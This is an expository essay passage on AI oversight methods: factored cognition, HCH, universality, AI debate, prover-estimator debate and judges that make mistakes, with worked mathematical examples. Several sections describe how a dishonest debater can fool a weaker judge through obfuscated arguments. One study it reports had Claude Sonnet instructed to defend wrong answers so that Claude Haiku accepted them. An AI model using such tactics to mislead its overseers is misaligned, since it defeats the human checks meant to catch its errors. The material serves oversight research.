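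But an obstruction need not have anything to do with stages. Christiano asks us to suppose that his brain contains a random function. Someone reads him a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and he responds with a one or a zero that nobody could predict without asking him. If this takes N seconds, no combination of shorter sessions will reveal his response to the full string. The team is obstructed because it lacks information. An obstruction also depends on the amplification method, so a better method may remove it, whereas a stage is supposed to belong to the thinker. The obstruction Christiano found most interesting is closer to a stage. It arises when a team has to work with concepts slightly too complicated for any one member to understand.

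### A relativity textbook by people who don't know calculus

Christiano's hardest example is a team that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The members are all copies of one person who has never learned calculus, and each copy works for one day. The natural approach would be for at least one of them to learn the theory, but perhaps nothing anyone could show her in a day would make her understand it. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, and they would have to explain the theory correctly even though none of them understands it. Christiano says this sounds like a hard problem.

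It looks possible to split up some hard thinking. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano argues that people can distribute any reasoning they can formalise, including calculus. Following the formal rules does the same work as a mathematician's intuition, but more slowly. Someone who has never heard of a derivative can learn in minutes that the rule for tⁿ is to multiply by n and lower the exponent by one, and can then turn t³ into 3t². He suggests that a team could even hold a theory in pieces. If the theory is that reality is the only thing that satisfies constraints A and B, one member can represent A and another B.

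A long derivation might well be split up this way, but the writers of a textbook also have to know which ideas will confuse a student and when a picture will help more than an equation. The team couldn't fully test a draft on its own members, because by assumption none of them can learn the theory in a day, so none could finish the book and report whether it made sense. They could check that each equation is valid, but none of them could judge whether the book teaches general relativity.

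The time each person has may matter more than the number of people. In the same discussion, Christiano asked a doubter whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, could really fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. The doubter conceded that they could probably match her. Each scientist might spend a day or two absorbing a summary of what the earlier ones had found, and the rest of the week adding to it. But he didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, even though their minutes add up to about 190 years. Nobody could absorb the summary in ten minutes, and the scientists would become "human transistors", parts of a machine whose thinking none of them followed.

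If that is right, a group can't do a task when its hardest concept takes longer to learn than any one member has. A group of people who each lived for a day would be unable to do any task that required a concept as slow to learn as those Carey studied.

### Running reasoning that nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first raised the objection from human transistors. MIRI published his criticisms together with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky called the team a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker who answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions. The room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the man would then have no way of getting his own taste in food into a restaurant order.

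Yudkowsky thought such a team couldn't invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Each member is clever but has only one day, starts with no maths beyond arithmetic and can reach algebra by the end. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for an engineer to use it, and someone without calculus would be very unlikely to invent such a comparison anyway. The only way he could see for the team to succeed was to operate, step by step, a program that did the thinking for them, which he compared to an immortal dog being trained to work a computer.

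Yudkowsky's main concern was safety. He argued that having good people operate the parts of a machine doesn't make the machine good. Letting them depart from their instructions wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the new method served good or evil ends. Christiano agreed that a system with well-meaning parts need not be benign. But he argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a powerful search for whatever scores highest, and that a team can avoid these while it becomes more capable. He also thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment.

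In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break such tasks into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later whether any had appeared, he said he thought not, and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped. The physics problems he then had in mind were easier than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Slow progress is evidence against the idea that splitting comes easily once people try, though it doesn't show that a task is impossible to split.

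The objection applies only partly to a judge who just checks the work. She doesn't have to invent the method, so the one-day limit is less of a problem for her. But Yudkowsky's point about the bureaucracy applies to approval as much as to good intentions. If a thousand judges each approve one step, nobody has approved the whole. His example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run it and confirm that it solves them, but it is much harder to confirm that it isn't also doing something else, such as secretly using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Christiano's reply makes this kind of check more important, since somebody now has to recognise harmful optimisation. Christiano hoped to give that job to an overseer smarter than the system it watches and able to see inside it. He wrote that if someone convinced him this was impossible, he would be largely convinced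 that he was doomed.

Christiano also saw AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat professional Go players, as a model for amplification. The program searched ahead from a position, trained a neural network to predict what the search would find, and then searched again with the better network. Yudkowsky answered that this process keeps improving the program's play because the rules of Go determine who has won. Without such a rule, a system that keeps refining its own opinions, as the textbook writers do, can judge whether it is improving only by those opinions.

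### What universality asks for

Christiano later tried to define exactly what a team would need to be able to do. He calls a team *universal* if it is at least as well informed as any simpler computation it has to deal with. He wanted this because a program could work against its overseers by using information they don't have. For example, if a program proposes a computer design with a hidden way in for attackers, a universal team will know about it.

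His definition relies on an outside observer. Suppose a program estimates that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, while the team examining the program estimates 30. An observer who hears both figures should then expect 30. If she moves any distance towards 40, she must think that the program has noticed something that the team missed. In symbols, the team *dominates* the program if

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ]

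where E stands for the observer's expectations, E₁(X) is the team's estimate of a quantity X, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about the beliefs of the team and the program. The equation has to hold for every such X and Φ. A universal team must dominate every program in this way while using only slightly more computing power than the program does.

Christiano requires the team to do at least as well as any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the program, though he doesn't say that it has beliefs in any deep sense. This is very demanding when the program found its methods by trial and error. For example, a program might try huge numbers of rules for recognising dogs in photographs and keep the one that works. That rule may depend on a curve that nobody has a word for. Because the rule works, the observer has reason to trust it, so the team can't ignore it and has to understand everything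 it implies about the next photograph.

The definition also depends on what the observer knows, because she won't defer to a team that lacks facts she has. Team members who see only small pieces of text can't use knowledge that depends on reading more, so Christiano proposed judging such a team from the standpoint of someone who also lacks that knowledge. When a reader asked why anyone should trust so poor a standpoint, he compared it to being persuaded that people who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to behave well. The system might then cause a disaster that any chemist would have seen coming. He still thought the assurance was worth having, but accepted that needing such a standpoint looked like a fault in the definition. The fault is serious if stages are real, because a lower-stage observer might declare a lower-stage team universal when neither can conceive of what is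 missing.

### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the usual example of thinking that doesn't seem to come in steps. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) retells a story in which a friend read him a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. What are n and x? Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, an expression built from fractions inside fractions, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

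The puzzle shows that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. The condition on the sums is the same as x² = n(n + 1)/2, and the street in the puzzle has 288 houses, with x = 204. A child could confirm this, since 204 × 204 and 288 × 289 ÷ 2 are both 41,616. The child could also try each n from 50 to 500 to confirm that there is no other answer. But the claim that one continued fraction covers every street needs a proof, and Ramanujan hadn't offered one.

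*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that people can verify results like Ramanujan's by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, and notes that mathematicians have now proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 results. It questions whether explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to them, which universality seems to require. A universal team would have to match an AI system that reasoned like Ramanujan, including on formulas that nobody had proved yet. One reply in the discussion was that the team would have to reverse-engineer the system, which might take far more computing power than running it. Another was that for some purposes the team could reject anything it couldn't understand with little computing power. That would protect the judge against falsehoods, but it would also reject much of what Ramanujan got right.

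This objection is mostly about producing answers, but it also applies to judging them when the reasoner has no steps to offer. Ramanujan's successors had to construct their own proofs of his results rather than check his reasoning, and some of that work took most of a century. Debate has the same limitation, since a debater who is right but can't say why has nothing to show the judge.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, thinks the objection misunderstands intuition. In *Intuition*, he argues that we use the word when we can't explain a result afterwards, and that it doesn't refer to a separate way of thinking. We also have no access to the computation behind catching a ball or knowing that 8 × 5 is 40, but we don't call these intuition, because catching a ball doesn't seem impressive enough to need an explanation and anyone can justify 40 by adding eights. Harth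 calls such operations *cognitive primitives* because they have no parts to the person who performs them. Ramanujan's primitives were exceptionally powerful, and a chess master has thousands that the rest of us lack.

If he is right, Ramanujan is not a special exception to factored cognition, but Harth doesn't find this reassuring. People usually acquire primitives through more experience than any debate or one-day job could supply, so a team must get by with roughly the primitives its members start with. Harth thinks the judge's checking doesn't require primitives as rare as those behind the discovery, and cites formal logic, in which a small fixed set of moves is enough to follow any proof. There is less reason for confidence outside mathematics. A doctor who reviews a diagnosis may need much the same trained eye as the doctor who made it.

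### Thoughts that interrupt each other

Steven Byrnes, who studies theories of the brain for what they imply about AI, has a different reason for pessimism. He thinks understanding consists of a great many small processes running in parallel, most of which stay inactive until a relevant situation arises. A programmer can work with the false rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because other processes interrupt when an exception might apply, such as when a file path appears in the code.

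He compares this to a good team meeting. Somebody sits quietly for an hour, then speaks up when she hears a suggestion that she tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he says, she would give her report at the start and leave, and nobody would think to call her back.

Harth had reached similar conclusions by another route but told Byrnes that a problem need not be unsolvable. Christiano had already answered a related worry, about searches in which one branch turns up something useful to another. He said that one branch could always recompute the other within itself, and that the extra computation wouldn't matter because training never runs the full tree. This gives one branch access to what the other finds, but it assumes that somebody in the first branch knows to consult the second. The woman in the meeting was useful because nobody had to ask her. The stronger version of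 HCH, in which copies persist and can message each other, makes a team more like a meeting, but people who have only small pieces of the problem may still not realise that they have something to add.

Debate handles this better because the opponent hears everything and has a strong incentive to interrupt. But the objection still applies to the judge. An experienced engineer who reads a complete design may sense a problem long before she can identify it. A judge who sees only one step gets no such warning about the rest of the design, so she depends on the opponent to notice the exception and then on her own ability to see why it matters.

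### The step that nobody can split

Harth points out that however finely people divide a problem, somebody eventually has to do some task without dividing it further. In HCH, that task is answering a question using the answers to its subquestions. In debate, it is judging the last statement. Harth believes it is a mistake to speak of a single factored cognition hypothesis because these tasks differ a good deal in difficulty.

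The person in HCH starts without knowing the answer and has to find a good way to divide the question. Harth compares her to a student, and the debater to a professor who already knows the clearest explanation. If a claim has a million possible explanations, only one of them easy to follow, and the student can examine a hundred at random, her chance of finding the easy one is 1 in 10,000, while the professor can present it without searching.

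The student can't delegate the search for good questions either. Harth argues that people find them by going back and forth, since each answer shows them what to ask next. In his model, every answered question increases a person's understanding by a fixed proportion c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 10%, someone with time for 20 questions multiplies her understanding by about 7. Someone who gains only 0.01% from each question but has a lifetime to ask 100,000 of them multiplies hers by about 22,000. The model is only an illustration, and real progress is much less even, but it suggests why many people with little time each might not match one person with a lifetime. Each copy also has to write down what it learns before another can use it, and some of it gets lost. Harth gave 85% odds that nobody at Ought would get a team of people new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes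 each, to solve anything like the hardest exercise in its textbook.

Christiano thinks producing and checking are less separate than this suggests. He expects the two tasks to be about equally hard for a team, because a team that can reliably evaluate arguments can also create them by proposing many and keeping the good ones. Harth would rule out most such searches, because a trained system couldn't imitate a process that takes so much work. Even if Christiano is right, his argument makes reliable checking the main problem. A large search will also turn up bad proposals that fool the evaluator.

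In debate the professor does the dividing, and Harth's idealised version shows what is left for the judge. One debater gives an answer and a list of statements in support of it. The list always includes the statement that the others together imply the answer. The opponent picks any statement on the list. The first debater must then either support that statement with a new list or stop and let the judge try to verify it. If she can't, because the statement is false or because she is unsure, the opponent wins. Debate in this form works if every true answer has a tree of explanations that ends, on every branch, in statements the judge can verify. (How much she could learn this way in principle is a question for complexity theory.)

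The statement "Now y = ab" means nothing to someone who hasn't seen what a and b stand for, so the shortest step in a debate may need the most background. The first debater's list also includes the claim that the parts imply the whole, so the opponent can send the judge straight to it. On Commons's account, a lower-stage judge should have the most trouble with this coordinating claim. The first debater can break it down further, but each new list includes another claim of the same kind, and at least one of them may need the coordination that the judge lacks.

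Harth works through an exercise from a university textbook on linear algebra. It says that for any linear operation T on seven-dimensional space, the combined operation T² + T + I never turns every vector into zero, however often one repeats it. (I is the operation that leaves every vector as it is.) He divides the proof into seven claims. One of them is

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

which anyone who remembers school algebra can verify without knowing what λ has to do with the problem. Another only requires the judge to look up a theorem. In an improved version, most of the middle of the proof shrinks to the claim that there is a positive number α by which the combined operation multiplies some nonzero vector. The rest of the argument needs nothing more about α, so the judge can ignore where it came from unless the opponent disputes it. This is much like Hora's way of building watches from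 units that hold together by themselves.

Two of the original seven claims require ideas from linear algebra, and a sensible opponent would choose one of those. The debater can explain these ideas in a few minutes. If the explanation took a year, the judge would still be unsure when the debate ended, and under Harth's rules the honest debater would lose even though their answer was true.

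## What complexity theory says about weak judges and strong provers

Complexity theorists study how much time and memory problems take to solve. They also study what a weak judge can learn by questioning a much stronger reasoner, called a *prover*, who may be lying. Their judge is usually a computer program that never gets tired or confused, so their theorems describe the best case for a human judge.

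The theorems build on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do.

### Freivalds's test

A judge can sometimes use a random test to check an answer that comes with no explanation. A classic example is Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test of whether two matrices (grids of numbers) were multiplied correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses this test as a model of how a person might check an AI system's work.

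Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B be the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of their product combines a row of A with a column of B. The first entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a prover instead offers C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so the last entry is wrong. The judge tosses two coins to get a pair t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t and A by the result, then multiplies C by t and compares the two answers. If C were right, they would always agree.

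| Coin tosses t | B × t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

The wrong product passes for two of the four possible outcomes of the coin tosses, and no wrong product of any size passes for more than half. If every coin stays fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero both times. Five independent checks therefore all miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32.

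The judge saves no work with two-by-two matrices, but with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications and five checks take about 15 million. The prover has to commit to C before the judge tosses her coins, because a prover who knew that t would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without being caught.

A judge needs only addition and multiplication to run the test, but understanding why it works requires an argument that covers every possible wrong product. A judge who couldn't follow that argument could still use the test, much as someone can apply the distributive law on trust.

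### How far debate can reach

In an *interactive proof*, the judge asks a prover of unlimited computing power a series of questions and uses random choices to catch lies. The judge works in *polynomial time*, so her effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

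Irving and colleagues showed that debate also reaches PSPACE, and that the judge doesn't need random choices. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and count the moves that come before H decides. With no moves, H answers alone and can solve the problems in P. With one move, H checks evidence from a single debater and can solve the problems in NP. With two moves, Alice offers x and Bob replies with y, and Alice wins only if there is an x that survives every possible y. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" condition. Computer scientists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as a statement with a polynomial number of these conditions, and debaters who play perfectly settle whether that statement is true.

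A debate about where to go on holiday shows why the extra moves help. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller, who judges the debate, would have chosen Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third and Bali again after the fourth. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate only when a debater sees no way to change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

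Debate can settle how many primes are in a range too large for anyone to search. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are 18. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are 11 up to 31 and 8 from 32 on. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. She then claims 4 primes from 32 to 47 and 4 from 48 to 63, and Bob again disputes the second figure. Because the total she is splitting is always too high, her figure for at least one half must be too high. After six splits, she must defend the claim that 49 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up to the total Alice is splitting, and then notice that 7 × 7 = 49. Doubling the range adds one round, so counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, would take 100 rounds.

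The same halving works for any long computation that involves no randomness. Alice states what the computer's memory holds halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed a million steps down to one.

The judge also doesn't need to read much of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of places she has to look grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length doubles the bound.

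Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly and can compute anything. Still, it shows that a weak judge need not be limited by her own ability if the debaters are good enough.

### A debate about every whole number

Alice claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A judge who can only do arithmetic tries 0, 1 and 2 and gets 41, 43 and 47, all prime. If she carried on by herself, she would get a prime every time up to n = 39, and after forty successes she would probably believe Alice.

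Bob names n = 40. The judge works out that 40 × 40 + 40 + 41 = 1,681. Bob tells her that this is 41 × 41. She checks the multiplication and rules against Alice.

The judge reached the right verdict without the concept "for every". She needed only the rule that Bob may name any whole number and Alice loses if the result isn't prime. Bob's freedom to choose replaces the words "for every". Even the child in Fodor's argument, whose logic has nothing that means "all", could judge this debate if she could multiply. More complicated claims take more moves. If Bob disputes the claim that for every prime there is a larger prime, he might name 13. Alice answers 17, and the judge checks that 17 is prime and larger than 13.

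The judge in Commons's example, who didn't know the distributive law, could do the same. If Alice proposed the false law a × (b + c) = a × b + c, Bob could suggest a = 3, b = 4 and c = 1, and the judge could calculate that the left side is 15 and the right side is 13. She would correctly reject a general law above her own order of complexity without knowing the true one.

The judge's verdict depends on Bob. If he had tried the numbers in order and given up at 39, he would have conceded, and the judge would have accepted a false claim without making a mistake. When a claim of this kind is true, she never sees a proof. She accepts it because a capable opponent who badly wanted a counterexample failed to produce one.

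### Mistakes that neither debater can find

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. The early rules left dishonest debaters many tricks. They could say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant, so a new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater who didn't know what had happened in the debate since. Dishonest debaters could also make only true claims that together suggested something false, so another change let the honest debater dispute which answer the claims supported.

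Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. To build such an argument, a dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds reasonable and would be useful if true. It should be one that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He asserts it, argues that it implies his answer, and then defends it in the same way with further subclaims. If his answer is wrong, he soon relies on some false subclaims, but he doesn't know which ones, and his opponent can't easily tell either. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying.

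Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater claims that it has none. He splits this into two claims, that there is no such factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors lie. If she could reliably tell at every split, she could factor the number, and much encryption is secure only if that is too hard. The dishonest debater can also respond to her proof that the test works by saying that one of its steps is wrong but he doesn't know which.

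In this case the judge might notice that one argument looks much more suspicious than the other. In the physics debates she often couldn't, because honest arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each portion had about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it.

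Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the honest debater can only guess where the error is, she picks the flawed step in 1 debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge examines a correct step and has no reason to reject the argument. An honest argument would pass in all 1,000. If the judge initially thought honest and dishonest arguments equally likely, seeing one correct step should raise her estimate that the argument is honest only to 50.025%. Her verdict is therefore unreliable, even though she judged every step correctly.

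Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to something close to a difference in stage. They argue that experts are justified in being 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson with 90% confidence in steps she can follow. An expert's concepts make the argument short, but the expert may trust them because of long experience rather than any argument from simpler concepts. Once a dishonest debater has rewritten the question in the layperson's terms, the expert's concepts may not help to find the mistake.

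If the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, the judge can no longer trust debate on everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano put the limit at MA, a much smaller class in which every true claim has a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a judge who can flip coins to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes a protocol in which an honest debater wins with only limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument. For a large change to a computer program, that would mean documentation that already included answers to every plausible objection.

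### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol that keeps the short debates but no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

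Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. Bob wins this debate even if neither of them can find the mistake, whereas in ordinary debate he would lose.

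Giving Bob this advantage creates a danger for honest provers, since he could defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest prover only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed from the correct one. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the changes go together,

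probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable. Overturning 2 of the 8 leaves a tie, so the claim fails. If someone picks the 2 at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to change. Since 1 = 4 × ¼, ρ is 4.

A proof whose 100 steps must all be right is much less stable. If someone spoils one step at random, each step has only a 1% chance of being the spoiled one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Bob could doubt every step by 1%, and even an honest Alice could show only that he was 1% off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some sound arguments of this kind because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. They suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant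 and using the protocol for less exact evidence. An argument like one of Piaget's structured wholes, where a change to any part alters the whole, would probably be unstable too.

The theorem has two halves. An honest prover who has a stable argument, and can answer all of its subclaims, wins against any estimator. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator can win on average even when the argument is unstable, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The risk is therefore mostly that the judge rejects something true. (The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

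"Comparable" here allows for a large factor. The bound on the estimator's effort grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so for the 12 studies the factor is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep q fixed, so the factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, but it could still be far too large in practice. They also prove that a good strategy for Bob exists but don't give a way to compute it, because their construction uses the true answers at every step. Training would have to find such a strategy. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions. The rewards push the debaters towards correct answers, but the judge may still be wrong about any single debate.

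### A judge who makes mistakes

Real judges misread numbers and lose their place. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with two error bounds for each check. One, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the judge carries out the check correctly, and for Freivalds's test it is ½. The other limits how often she carries out the check wrongly. If c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

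1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose she does each round of Freivalds's test correctly 90% of the time. A wrong product then passes one round with a probability of at most 0.55, and all five rounds with a probability of at most 0.55⁵, or about 5%. That isn't much worse than the 1 in 32 bound when she makes no mistakes. Her mistakes do more harm to correct products, because any mistake might make one fail. A correct product's probability of passing all five rounds could be as low as 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

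Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail by accident. The limit on false acceptances therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum exceeds the maximum, and then the bounds can't guarantee that a review of any length will meet both limits.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with 20-by-20 matrices in which the judge should accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of correct ones. If the judge does each check correctly about 99% of the time, five rounds of Freivalds's test meet both limits, while four are too few and six too many. Multiplying the matrices directly misses the first limit, because they assume that the longer calculation leads to an error about 6% of the time. If they halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it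 also meets both limits. Splitting the work therefore helps only if the pieces are easier by enough to offset their greater number, and Zhang and colleagues haven't measured this with people.

They also consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes by testing one of its 100 requirements at random each time. If she is right 90% of the time, she needs 332 passed checks to push the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, because a clash may break only one requirement. In a matrix product, by contrast, a wrong entry makes at least half of all possible tests fail. An obfuscated argument is like the schedule, in that a flaw may show up in very few checks. The PCP theorem shows that any fully formal proof can be rewritten so that a mistake anywhere in it shows up in a large share of random spot checks. But someone would first have to make the argument formal, and no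 human judge could follow the rewritten version.

Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test whether surviving questioning is a sign of a good answer. In each one, an AI model answered a question and another challenged the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. Answers that Sonnet hadn't changed and Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. A pair of GPT models gave a similar result, but with a pair of Gemini models the difference was small enough to be chance. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model, the number rose to 18, though this increase could also be chance.

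On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. About 19% of all the first answers were right, compared with 15% of those Haiku accepted, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging GPT-5.5 on the same questions, did much better, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims and questioned only those it partly understood, but the simulations can't confirm this. They also don't test the theorems, because the judging models followed no fixed checks and no person took part.

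### What the theorems take for granted

All these results assume that the claim is a computation whose smallest steps the judge can decide. In the theorem about PSPACE, the judge is a program that always gives the correct verdict. In prover-estimator debate, human judgments settle the smallest questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate treat such judgments as correct by definition. If people consistently misunderstand some kind of small step, the debaters will learn to agree with the misunderstanding.

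The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the debaters show her. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The guarantees also cover only the formal version of the claim. Zhang and colleagues note that somebody still has to justify the match between that version and the original claim, and they exclude contested judgments and questions of preference.

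For stage theory, the most important assumption in these theorems is that the rule for combining the parts is given in advance. In the debate about counting primes, the judge adds two numbers. In prover-estimator debate, a fast program known to everyone computes the answer to a question from the answers to its subquestions. According to Commons, this coordination of parts is what is new at a higher stage. If someone can write it down as such a rule, a lower-stage judge can get a reliable signal from an able opponent. But if the debaters disagree about the rule itself, such as how to weigh cost against waiting times in the transit comparison, and neither can reduce that question to one the judge can answer, the debate never reaches a step she can decide.

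## What logic says about reducing strong reasoning to weak

Logicians can describe a gap between two reasoners exactly by giving them different assumptions. A *formal theory* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules, and therefore whether a series of statements is a proof. A theory "proves" a statement if a proof of it exists in that theory.

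Suppose the judge accepts only what she can prove in *Peano arithmetic*. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. The reasoner uses the standard set theory, *ZFC*, whose axioms state which collections exist and are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Without the axiom that there is an infinite set, ZFC would be only as strong as Peano arithmetic, so the reasoner's advantage is that he may treat an infinite collection as a finished object.

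### Goodstein's sequences

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem about whole numbers that separates these two reasoners. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) defines the sequences it concerns. To build one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on. For example, 266 is 2⁸ + 2³ + 2, which becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. To get the next term, we change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. For the term after that, we write the result in the same way using powers of 3, change every 3 into a 4 and subtract 1, and the base continues to go up by one with each term. Starting from 266, the next term has 39 digits and the one after it has 617.

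The sequence that starts from 3 is short:

| Base | Term written in that base | Value | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By base 4 the term is smaller than the base, so there is nothing left to change and the sequence can only fall.

The sequence that starts from 4 continues 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and climbs for about a quarter of its length, stays level for another quarter, then falls by 1 at each step for the remaining half. It reaches 0 after 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps, a number with over 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from.

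### The step that Peano arithmetic can't supply

The proof uses *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω × 2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. The proof replaces the base with ω in every term of a Goodstein sequence, as in the last column of the table. Changing every 3 into a 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because both turn into ω, but subtracting 1 always produces a smaller ordinal. For the sequence that starts at 4, the ordinals begin with ω^ω and then drop to ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2, even though the numbers rise from 4 to 26.

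A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. A step down from ω lands on some whole number, perhaps a billion, which leaves at most a billion more steps. A step down from ω × 2 might land on ω plus a million, but after at most a million more steps the sequence reaches ω or a whole number, and then the first case applies. The same reasoning extends to the larger ordinals, so every Goodstein sequence must end.

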